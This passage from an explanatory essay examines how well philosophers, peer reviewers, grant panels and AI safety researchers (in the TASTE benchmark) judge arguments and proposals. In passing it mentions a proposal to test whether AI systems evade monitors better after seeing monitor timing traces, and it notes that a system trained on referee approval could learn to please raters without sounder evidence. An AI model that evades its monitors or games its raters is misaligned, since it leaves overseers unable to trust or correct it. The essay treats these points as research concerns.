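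Tobia avoided the problem with labels by showing people complete arguments. In June 2013 he recruited 64 people through the Prosblogion, a blog popular with theologians and philosophers of religion. All had studied philosophy or theology, and over 70% had at least a master's degree. They read two short arguments about a being with "maximal greatness", in random order.

| | Argument for | Argument against |
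|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Whatever is possibly necessary is necessary | The same |
| Definition | A maximally great being is one that, necessarily, exists and is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good | The same |
| Premise | Possibly, there is such a being | Possibly, there is no such being |
| Conclusion | There is such a being | There is no such being |

Philosophers often explain these arguments in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. Something is necessary if it holds in every possible world. By definition, a maximally great being exists either in every possible world or in none, so if even one world contains such a being, ours does too, and if even one world lacks it, no world contains it.

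Participants rated each argument's strength from 1 to 10 and said whether it was valid, after a reminder that this meant whether the conclusion followed logically. Tobia subtracted each person's strength rating for the argument against from their rating for the argument for. The average difference was +2.43 among theists, +0.43 among agnostics and −1.20 among atheists. The difference still varied with religious belief after he controlled for education or specialism. Among theists, 88% said the argument for was valid, but only 65% said the argument against was valid.

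Tobia thinks the two arguments are equally good, so unbiased philosophers should have rated them alike. This is doubtful for ratings of strength. If a maximally great being exists in all possible worlds or none, then "possibly, there is such a being" is true exactly when "there is such a being" is true. Someone who is 90% confident that God exists should therefore be 90% confident in the first argument's premise and only 10% confident in the second argument's. If "strong" means "likely to be sound", a convinced theist who rated the two arguments equally would be making a mistake.

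Tobia has some sympathy for the idea that different starting beliefs explain the strength ratings, but he objects that philosophers are supposed to judge an argument separately from everything else they believe about its conclusion. A consequentialist (someone who thinks that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong) should be able to spot a bad argument for consequentialism, even if there are many good ones. His objection is reasonable when people can assess the premises independently of the conclusion. In Tobia's pair of arguments, though, nobody can assess the crucial premise without also taking a view on whether God exists.

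Validity is different, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on whether either is true. As Tobia notes, it is hard to see how different starting beliefs could explain the gap between 88% and 65%. This gap is his best evidence of bias, but it is weak evidence, because one argument is harder to follow than the other. The argument for uses the opening assumption directly, while the argument against requires the reader to suppose that there is such a being, see that it would then exist in every world, and notice that this contradicts the premise. Philosophers of any religion could miss a step like that. If belief were responsible, the gap should be larger among theists than among everyone else. It was 23 percentage points among theists and 10 among both atheists and agnostics, but each of those two groups had only about ten people, so one person's answer could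 shift the result by about 10 points.

### Order and framing

Experimenters can rule out differences in background belief by randomly varying something irrelevant, such as the order in which philosophers read the same cases. Random assignment should give each group about the same mix of convictions, so a consistent difference between the groups' judgements must come from the order.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked more than 300 philosophers, as well as academics from other fields and people outside academia, to judge pairs of moral cases, including versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it to a track where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the trolley's path. Most people object more to pushing than to switching,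 but those who read about pushing first are more likely to judge the two alike.

The order effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other two groups. After presenting the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. The order of the cases substantially affected which principles philosophers endorsed, even though they had all read the same cases by then and so had the same information.

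In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested nearly 500 philosophers and a comparison group of other academics. This time they also varied the wording of a problem based on one by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original, a disease threatens 600 people, and the safe option is described either as saving 200 of them or as letting 400 die. The outcome is the same, but people are more willing to gamble when they read about deaths. Philosophers were as susceptible as the other academics to both wording and order. Making them wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce these effects. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue.

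Timothy Williamson defended philosophical expertise in *Philosophical Expertise and the Burden of Proof* (2011). He argued that trained philosophers pay closer attention to the details of a case, and that critics who doubt this need evidence that philosophical training is less effective than other kinds. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's studies provide some of that evidence. Regina Rini objects in *How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise* (2015) that the cases in these studies were already familiar to the philosophers but not to the other participants, so the two groups were not doing the same task. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years may be reconstructing an old opinion instead of judging the case afresh. That limits what the comparison shows about unfamiliar cases, although we might expect an old opinion to be steadier than a new one. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann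 tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022). Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases they did slightly better than the laypeople.

Another reply is that philosophers train mainly to analyse arguments, while these experiments mostly measured gut reactions to cases. Someone whose view of the trolley problem shifts may still be good at noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow. But many philosophical arguments, such as the critique about the person born without legs, use a reaction to a case as a premise, so ratings of those arguments would probably shift too.

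### How much philosophers disagree

If philosophers' views affect how they judge arguments, it matters how widely those views differ. David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey collected the views of 1,785 philosophers, mostly in the English-speaking world. About 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical, and 32% rejected or leaned against it. 62% thought that there are objective moral facts, and 26% thought that there are not. 59% thought that free will is possible even if earlier events determine everything, 19% thought that we have free will but that it would be impossible if they did, and 11% thought that we have none. Atheists outnumbered theists by 67% to 19%.

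Specialists don't always side with the majority. Nathan Hanna, in *Philosophical success* (2014), points out that in the previous survey, from 2009, 72.8% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism, but 72.3% of those specialising in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. The specialists may know the arguments better, or theists may be more likely to choose the subject. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, so a developer who wants sound ratings can't use it to decide which group to hire.

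Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), compares philosophy's record with that of mathematics. Of the 23 problems David Hilbert set in 1900, about ten had clear solutions that everyone accepted when Chalmers was writing, and another seven had partial ones. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

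Chalmers thinks this is because opponents can nearly always deny a premise without much embarrassment. A mathematician who rejects a standard axiom to avoid a theorem has to give up a lot, whereas a philosopher who rejects a plausible premise often just ends up with a more sophisticated version of the same view. Philosophers sometimes start by rejecting the conclusion and then look for a premise to deny. The arguments that do convince nearly everyone tend to be against fairly specific theories, and seldom establish a positive answer to a big question.

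Chalmers adds that people's existing commitments affect how far arguments move them. Philosophers already have firm views on physicalism, and his arguments against it seem to have changed fewer minds than the argument he made with Andy Clark that a person's mind can extend into notebooks and other tools. Few people had strong opinions on that question beforehand.

### Would a good argument convince everyone?

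The philosopher Peter van Inwagen draws a much bleaker conclusion from this disagreement. *The Problem of Evil and the Argument from Evil* (2002), the Gifford Lectures' summary of his lectures, describes his test for philosophical arguments. In an imagined debate, an ideal speaker presents the argument to an audience of ideal agnostics, who initially lean neither way, and an equally ideal opponent points out every weakness. The argument succeeds if it would eventually convince the audience of its conclusion, and otherwise it fails.

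Xingming Hu's *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* (2017) describes the debaters and audience as having the highest possible intelligence and skill in logic. They are honest and endlessly patient, with a quiet room, a blackboard, and as much chalk and time as they need. Van Inwagen chose a neutral audience because he doubted that any argument for a substantive philosophical claim could convert a determined opponent, however rational.

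Even so, he concludes that every argument for a substantive philosophical claim fails. The claim that free will is incompatible with determinism is substantive in his sense, while the claim that a particular definition of knowledge is wrong is too minor to count. His evidence is that real philosophers still disagree after examining the well-known arguments for a long time, in conditions he thinks are close enough to the ideal debate. He reasons that if any of those arguments could convince ideal agnostics, its conclusion would very probably have more support among philosophers than any substantive claim has.

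In *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* (2007), John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini find it puzzling that van Inwagen rejects stricter tests because no argument could pass them, when on his own account no substantive argument passes his test either. A test that every substantive argument fails cannot distinguish the good ones from the bad. They suggest counting an argument as at least partly successful if it makes a neutral listener somewhat more inclined to accept its conclusion. This standard would suit a rating scale better than van Inwagen's, which an argument either passes or fails.

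Hanna also objects that van Inwagen doesn't settle how much evidence the audience needs. Van Inwagen compares the audience to a criminal jury, which must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, but elsewhere he seems to use weaker standards. An argument that makes its conclusion substantially more likely than not could fail the jury's standard and still be a good argument. Hanna adds that the audience might split, because even ideal agnostics, who are free of bias and incompetence, might have different intuitions about whether a premise is plausible. Hanna would therefore require only that enough of the audience accept that the argument meets an appropriate standard of evidence.

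He also argues that very demanding standards tend to be self-defeating. Suppose someone argues that a philosophical argument succeeds only if it convinces more than 70% of philosophers. That argument probably wouldn't convince more than 70% of philosophers. Van Inwagen's thesis that all substantive arguments fail has the same problem, since it seems to be a substantive philosophical thesis itself.

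Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly object to the idea of an ideal agnostic, and Hu sets out their objection and tries to answer it. An obviously valid argument from premises everybody knows to an important conclusion should count as successful if any philosophical argument does. But ideally rational people who knew the premises would already have drawn the conclusion, so none of them could be agnostic about it. The argument would then have no agnostics to convince, and van Inwagen's test would wrongly count it as a failure.

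Hu replies that even a perfect logician can know two facts without ever considering them together. Someone might know that flowers are a plant's reproductive organs and that people put flowers on graves, yet never have thought that people put reproductive organs on graves. An argument can succeed by bringing such facts together. McGrath and Kelly could answer that an infinitely patient audience would already have worked through all the combinations, so Hu proposes giving the audience unlimited time only once the debate begins. This may save the definition, but Hu concedes that it makes the audience less ideal. It also doesn't show that real disagreement reveals what that audience would think. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Being, Freedom, and Method*, the volume that includes McGrath and Kelly's chapter, suggests that only God has a real chance of knowing what the audience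 would think.

In *Knockdown Arguments* (2013), Nathan Ballantyne calls an argument "knockdown" if anyone who understands it, and has no reason to doubt that they do, would be strongly irrational to reject its conclusion. Such an argument ought to produce agreement, but it won't if the audience is biased or confused. Philosophical arguments are hard to present clearly and easy to misunderstand, so Ballantyne sees no strong reason to expect philosophers to agree even if they already had knockdown arguments.

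Ballantyne also thinks that philosophers may get some knockdown arguments from other fields. Historians have established that the jazz pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925. It follows that the world did not begin five minutes ago, a philosophical claim that sceptics have questioned. John Keller's *On Knockdown Arguments* (2015, abstract on PhilArchive) objects that an argument can be knockdown in history but beg the question in philosophy. This seems right about Peterson, because anyone who seriously wondered whether the world was five minutes old would also wonder whether the records of his birth were genuine. The objection does not affect Ballantyne's distinction between what does convince people and what should convince them.

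### Whether disagreement shows unsoundness

A sound argument can fail to convince competent people, because they can reject a true premise. Chalmers accepts that there is little agreement among philosophers, but he argues that human beings are too far from ideal for this to show that no argument would succeed with van Inwagen's ideal audience. He does think the disagreement shows that few arguments for positive conclusions could persuade every competent philosopher, since the most capable philosophers disagree roughly as much as the rest.

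Convincing people also doesn't guarantee that an argument is sound. Van Inwagen draws his ideal agnostics from our own time and culture, so they share its widespread beliefs, some of which may be false. He accepts that an eighteenth-century audience might have been convinced that space is infinite by an argument that would not convince people today. Ballantyne thinks nineteenth-century physicists probably had knockdown arguments for the existence of the luminiferous ether, a substance they believed carried light but which doesn't exist.

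Disagreement sets a minimum on how many experts are mistaken about the conclusion. 52% of philosophers accept or lean towards the view that the mind is entirely physical, and 32% reject or lean against it. Assuming that the question has an answer and that philosophers understand it in the same way, at least about a third are wrong. Any of them who rely on a deductive argument for their view are relying on an unsound one, since its conclusion is false.

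This minimum applies to conclusions, and philosophers might be better at judging arguments. Chalmers says many philosophers can agree that an argument is good, even if it doesn't persuade them, in the sense that its premises have independent support and it might move a neutral observer. That fits the LMCA case where raters who disagreed about a critique's conclusion came to agree on its strength. It may also explain why theists and atheists gave the argument from evil similar marks.

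### Telling bias from background belief

Rational raters can disagree sharply about a conclusion while agreeing on how good the argument for it is. Suppose a theist is 90% confident that God exists and an atheist is 10% confident. Both accept that the suffering in the world is four times as likely if there is no God. Under Bayes' rule, the theist's confidence should fall to about 69% and the atheist's to about 3%. They will then disagree if a researcher asks whether the argument shows that there is no God, but both will answer "four to one" if asked how strongly the evidence favours atheism.

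Biased raters could give exactly the same answers to the first question as unbiased ones. De Cruz and De Smedt's respondents gave each argument a single rating of strength, and so did Tobia's participants, who were also asked about validity. Some may have been judging how far an argument should move them, and others whether they accepted it. Even if all of them were perfectly rational, rewarding an AI system for such ratings would favour conclusions that the raters already believed.

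Asking raters to judge the premises separately from how well they support the conclusion would help, because a rater's belief about the conclusion should not affect their judgement of whether it follows. Premise ratings are harder to interpret. A rater who learns that plausible premises lead to an absurd conclusion has good reason to doubt the premises, but a biased rater would give the same reason. Each rater's answers should at least be consistent. If someone calls an argument valid and is 80% confident that all its premises are true, they should be at least 80% confident in its conclusion.

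A better test would ask philosophers to rate pairs of arguments with the same logical structure, one for a conclusion they accept and one for a conclusion they reject, with an invalid step deliberately included in half of the pairs. Whether a step is valid does not depend on the reader's beliefs about God. If theists missed more of the errors in arguments for theism, and atheists missed more of those in arguments for atheism, their beliefs would be distorting their judgement. Tobia's experiment came close to this design, but both of its arguments were valid and it had too few atheists.

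Such a result would need careful interpretation, because it is reasonable to check an argument harder when its conclusion seems false. Most people would sooner look for a mistake in a proof that 1 equals 2 than in a proof that 2 equals 2. The experimenter could reduce this problem by telling participants that any argument might contain a planted error and giving them equal time for each. If participants still missed more errors in arguments for their own side, a panel made up mostly of one side would let those errors through, whether the cause was prejudice or less effort.

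## Referees of papers and research proposals

Before publishing a paper, a journal's editor usually sends it to two or three specialists, called referees or reviewers, who read it separately and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. Conferences and research funders do much the same. Because editors and funders keep the recommendations, peer review has produced far more data on how experts judge other people's arguments than any rating experiment has.

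Papers and proposals may contain statistics or proofs, but the step from results to conclusions, or from a plan to its expected benefits, is usually an informal argument. Referees judge whether the work is new and important as well as whether it is sound, and most records contain a single verdict that combines all three.

### Agreement between referees

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, and the average kappa, in studies that reported one, was 0.17. The intraclass correlation is almost the same as in the earlier worked example, where a single rater's marks could correlate with soundness at 0.58 at most.

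The true figure may be lower. Studies with more manuscripts tended to find less agreement, and the average fell to 0.23 under a method that gives large studies more weight. Results from small studies vary more by chance, and those that happen to show high agreement may be easier to publish. Bornmann and colleagues conclude that reports of high agreement are less credible than reports of low agreement.

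The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, have twice measured agreement between whole committees. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence had two committees independently review the same 166 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 43 (26%). The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23%. Kappa was about 0.33 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021, twice the average for journal referees. We might expect committees to agree more than individual referees, because each committee's decision draws on several referees and a more senior reader who weighs their reports.

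### What the figures mean for one paper

Kappa can be converted into the chance that a second committee would overturn the first. If both committees accept the same share of papers, then

chance that the second accepts a paper the first accepted = share accepted + kappa × (1 − share accepted)

This equals the share accepted when kappa is 0, because the two decisions are then independent, and 100% when kappa is 1. The formula for rejections is the same but uses the share rejected. The table applies both formulas to journal referees, assuming that each recommends accepting a fifth of papers, and to the 2021 NeurIPS committees, which each accepted about 23%.

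| | Kappa | Second accepts what the first accepted | Second rejects what the first rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lotteries that each accept 20% | 0 | 20% | 80% |
| Two journal referees | 0.17 | 34% | 83% |
| Two NeurIPS committees | 0.34 | 49% | 85% |

So a second NeurIPS committee would reject about half of the papers that the first accepted, which matches the organisers' own count. Acceptance by one committee roughly doubled a paper's chances with the other, so the decision is informative, but an author whose paper was narrowly rejected could reasonably blame luck.

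The committees agreed much more often on rejections, but mostly by chance. Two committees that each rejected four in five papers at random would still reject 80% of the papers the other rejected.

How often reviewers agree also depends on where the cut-off falls. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, reviewers scored grant applications on a scale where 1 is excellent, and the researchers treated any score better than 2 as fundable. Pairs of reviewers agreed about fundability on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best ones, even though their scores were further apart on the poorer ones. Two reviewers who rate a weak application "fair" and "deficient" would both refuse to fund it, but a gap of the same size between "excellent" and "good" puts them on opposite sides of the cut-off.

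There is some evidence that referees are better at recognising weak work than strong work. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence followed up the papers from the first NeurIPS experiment, seven years after it took place. Higher review scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

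*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* found an exception to this pattern at a German journal, where referees agreed substantially about acceptance but not about rejection. The paper also argues that Cohen's kappa makes peer review look less reliable than it is, because of the paradoxes Gwet describes, and recommends alternatives that are less sensitive to how common each verdict is. But a different statistic would not change the NeurIPS result, in which one committee rejected half the papers the other accepted.

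### Reviewers of grant proposals

Reviewers of research proposals judge work that nobody has done yet, and they agree about as poorly as journal referees. For a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recruited 43 experienced reviewers, divided them into four panels modelled on those of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and gave them 25 cancer research applications. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer together than two scores for different applications.

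The ratings may look like pure noise partly because the applications were all good: the NIH had eventually funded all 25, some of them after revision. Raters agree less when the items differ less in quality, as with the law students' middling diagrams. Reviewers who can't rank 25 good applications might still separate them from bad ones. But that wouldn't much help a funder that can afford only some of the good ones, or a developer whose AI system already writes competent arguments.

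Agreement is somewhat higher in wider samples. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier intraclass correlations for single reviewers of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation, 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund, and 0.29 at a Norwegian funder that had tried to improve agreement. At these levels, a funder would have to average the scores of between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

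Hesselberg and colleagues then analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They used Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's classification of "noise". Some reviewers are harsher than others about everything (level noise). Some are harsh about particular kinds of proposal, such as those with a lot of statistics (pattern noise). And the same reviewer might give a different score on another day (occasion noise).

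They measured how far each score lay from the average for the same application. Only 3.1% of the variation in these distances came from reviewers who habitually strayed from the average. Another 24.1% arose because some applications divided reviewers more than others did, and 55.2% remained unexplained. If ratings of AI-written arguments vary similarly, a developer who drops the raters who habitually stray from the average will remove very little of the noise.

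Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the topic disagreed slightly more than general panel members, the opposite of what Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted. Specialists may notice different things, or hold firmer views about which methods work, so this doesn't mean that they judge worse. As predicted, reviewers with more responsibility for examining an application agreed slightly more, but most of the effects in the study were small.

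Hesselberg and colleagues describe reliability at the four funders as moderate, with average intraclass correlations of 0.50 to 0.65. These figures are ordinary for a panel, though they would be high for a single reviewer, because averaging the scores of three to five reviewers whose individual scores correlate at only 0.27 gives reliability in the same range.

The European Union's Marie Curie research grants seem to be an exception. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, studied 24,897 proposals, each with three reviewers. A reviewer's score was typically 5.4 points out of 100 from the proposal's average, which Pina and colleagues regard as good agreement. But whether 5.4 points is small depends on how much the proposals differ. If most of them scored between 75 and 90, reviewers could stay within five points of the average and still put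 many proposals in the wrong order. The three reviewers then met to agree a joint score, which was usually very close to the average of their individual scores.

*Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) may have the most relevant of these results for philosophy. It analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and found higher reliability in the humanities than in the biosciences. Reviewers can evidently be fairly consistent even in fields without experiments. However, the humanities proposals may simply have varied more in quality, which would raise the intraclass correlation even if reviewers judged no better.

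### Errors that experimenters planted

Referees can agree and still be wrong, but an experimenter who adds errors to a paper knows what a careful referee should find. Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn did this in 1998 with a paper that the *BMJ*, a medical journal, had already accepted. They added eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports mentioned two of these on average. About one in six mentioned none, and only a tenth mentioned four or more. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports affected how many weaknesses they found.

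Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test with 607 *BMJ* reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major errors. The errors included conclusions that the results did not justify and a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper helped only slightly.

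A referee may notice more errors than they report, or stop looking after finding two fatal flaws, so a short report recommending rejection may reflect good judgement. This cannot fully explain the unreported errors, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper pointed out the biased assignment of patients, the error caught most often, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Many referees therefore recommended accepting a paper, or at least revising it, without mentioning that its central comparison was unreliable.

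More referees would catch more errors. If each referee independently had a 30% chance of finding any given error, three referees would together miss about a third of the errors and ten would miss about 3%. Real errors vary in difficulty, so a panel would miss a larger share of the subtle ones, which are also the most likely to remain in arguments from an AI system trained on referees' ratings.

These were medical papers, and most of the errors broke well-known rules for running a trial. A checklist can remind a referee to ask how patients were assigned, but an informal argument may go wrong in ways no checklist covers. On the other hand, a philosophical argument may be a page long, and a rater can spend half an hour on it. Still, the experiments show that an expert's approval is weak evidence that a text is free of serious errors, even ones the expert would recognise if somebody pointed them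 out.

### Results that suit the referee

Michael Mahoney (1977) tested whether referees judge a study's methods by its results. He asked 75 reviewers from a behaviourist psychology journal to assess a manuscript about whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it. Behaviourists tended to think that rewards were effective and harmless. Every version of the manuscript described the same procedure, but some reported results that supported the behaviourist view and others reported results that contradicted it.

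Reviewers rated the methods on a scale from 0 to 6, giving an average of about 4.2 when the results supported behaviourism and about 2.4 when they contradicted it. Reviewers who had read the same version also agreed poorly with each other.

Mahoney's reviewers have less of an excuse than Tobia's theists and atheists. A surprising result may justify checking the methods more carefully, but both groups of reviewers read the same description of the methods, so either group could have found any fault in it.

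The manuscript contained a small inconsistency that Mahoney had not planned. About 71% of the reviewers who read unwelcome results noticed it, compared with 25% of those who read welcome ones. This is close to the test with planted invalid steps proposed in the previous section. With only 75 reviewers spread over several versions, the percentages are rough. But the difference matters for rewarding an AI system, because referees who liked the conclusion missed the error more often.

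### Importance and novelty

Several studies compare referees' verdicts with the later success of papers or grants. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-analysed 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20% of applications to the NIH. Within that group, the scores poorly predicted which grants would lead to widely cited publications. The German medical journal's referees did no better at predicting citations.

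These results are better evidence of how well referees judge importance than of how well they judge soundness. Researchers cite work because it is useful, fashionable or famous, and sometimes to refute it. A referee who correctly approved a careful but dull paper would score badly on this measure.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced each of 120 published management papers to a summary of its research question and theory, leaving out the methods and results. Readers could judge whether an idea was interesting but not whether the study supported it, so this design comes closer to separating the two judgments. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers, guessed which of four tiers of journal had published each paper.

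Agreement was close to zero, with kappas of 0.03 to 0.05. A majority vote of the editors and board members picked the right tier 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Bornmann and colleagues found a higher average kappa, 0.17, for whole manuscripts. Methods and results might make it easier for referees to agree, but the studies differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish this.

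Gong and colleagues trained a small language model on where earlier papers had appeared, and it got 59.2% right, well above the experts. It could not have been detecting bad methods, because the summaries did not describe any methods. It must have learned which questions and ways of framing them the leading journals prefer. A system rewarded for pleasing referees could learn the same thing, and its acceptance rate would rise without any improvement in its evidence.

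### TASTE: judging AI safety proposals

Developers hope that AI systems will soon do much of the research on AI safety, which would require them to tell good research ideas from bad ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well researchers agree about the quality of such ideas, in order to use their preferences as a test for language models.

The team started from 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, inferred questions that might have prompted those proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. Several rounds of selection left 45 questions with three proposals each, or 135 proposals. One proposal is to test whether an AI system becomes better at evading its monitors after seeing traces of how they work, such as delays in their responses, by comparing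 the success of attacks with and without that information.

Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them scored each set of three proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and said whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed them about six minutes alone with each proposal and four minutes to discuss it, far less than the LMCA raters spent on each item in their rating test.

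Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking whether researchers in one pair preferred the same proposal as researchers in the other. The two pairs had not talked to each other, so a persuasive colleague could not have produced agreement between them. LMCA's raters, by contrast, all took part in the same discussions.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
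|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed barely more often than the 50% expected by chance, and discussion alone did not help. Agreement rose to 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. More than half of those came from a single researcher, whose agreement with the others rose only from 59% to 62%. The improvement was larger among the other six researchers who expressed strong confidence, but most of them contributed only a few comparisons.

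Discussion itself seems to have helped the confident raters. Averaging two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, so the benefit did not come just from combining two opinions.

The 53% figure implies that individual first impressions were not very accurate. Suppose that one proposal in each pair was better, and that researchers made mistakes independently. If each chose correctly with probability *p*, two of them would agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.53 when *p* is about 0.62. If the researchers shared some mistakes, they were right less than about 62% of the time.

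### What the researchers disagreed about

Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, went through transcripts of the discussions and sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. Patient reading or a literature search would fix most of these.

The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. These facts bear on soundness, because a proposal argues that an experiment will be informative, and that argument is unsound if its premises are false. But the researchers could not settle them by reading more carefully, because someone would have to run the experiments and, in some cases, build the future systems.

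Another 21% arose because researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and ease of completion. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether attempts to trick a model into misbehaving leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step that other work could build on. A colleague thought it too obvious. They understood each other's reasons but kept their opposing rankings. Neither had made an error about the proposal, so their disagreement is not evidence about whether experts can recognise a sound argument.

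The scoring instructions encouraged such judgements. They told researchers to mark down ideas that added nothing to published work and to overlook faults that would be easy to fix later. Researchers separately scored each proposal's experimental approach, which is the closest TASTE comes to a score for soundness, but the instructions described this score as less important than the overall one.

Baig and colleagues also had several language models compare the proposals in each pair on separate qualities. The researchers' final choices correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the models' judgements of which proposal was more novel, but at only 0.07 to 0.23 with their judgements of which was more important. This suggests that what the researchers shared was partly a taste for new ideas. It doesn't show that they ignored importance, because the models may be poor judges of it.

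### How filtering changes what the benchmark measures

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if at least one researcher had scored the two at least two points apart on the five-point scale and had strong confidence in both scores after discussion. That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. This reduced the set to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

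Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal as the benchmark's label in an estimated 77% of pairs. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement. The estimate also depends on which pairs the limit removed, and removing pairs at random gave estimates from 70% to 82%.

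TASTE filters out the pairs on which researchers were unsure or saw little difference, which makes sense because a test needs reliable answers. But 77% then describes how well researchers agree when one of them is confident that there is a large gap. For two proposals picked at random, 53% is the better guide. A system in training often produces several answers of similar quality, so the rater has to make the close comparisons that TASTE leaves out.

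Filtering by confidence also changes whose judgement the benchmark represents. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, three (including that one) supplied 79, and four of the ten supplied none. Researchers may be confident because they know the topic or because they tend to be confident about everything. Comparing their labels with other researchers' scores guards against purely personal tastes, but not against a preference common among AI safety researchers.

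Unfiltered ratings are no better. In a separate trial without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers compared Opus 4.6's carefully selected proposals with human-written ones and with ones the same model had produced without the elaborate procedure. The selected proposals won about half the time in each comparison. The raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, so Baig and colleagues attributed the result mostly to noise. A developer who used those ratings as a reward would have rewarded the expert's idea and the quick draft almost equally.

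### How language models scored

Fable 5 matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, the best result of any model in the August 2026 paper. The lowest score was about 41%. With so few pairs, a model that guessed could easily score between 40% and 60%, so most of the models did no better than chance. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length.

Some of the failures had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 points better on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%.

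Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with the researchers, partly because Fable 5 scored 69%.

The comparison with the human figure of 77% is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and the models had not. A more basic problem is that the answer key consists of researchers' preferences. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgement without relying on anyone's preferences. Models designed a series of experiments on a fixed problem, a separate program ran them, and the score depended on the results. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best attempts by human experts, reaching the same scores with less than half the computing for experiments.

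Designing experiments for a given problem and choosing which problem to work on are different skills, and models may be good at one and bad at the other. The poor scores on TASTE could also have another explanation. A low score means that a model disagrees with ten researchers, whose first impressions mostly agreed with one another hardly more than chance would predict. It is evidence of bad judgement only if the researchers chose the better proposals, and finding that out would require carrying out the research.

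## Judges in courts and in debating competitions

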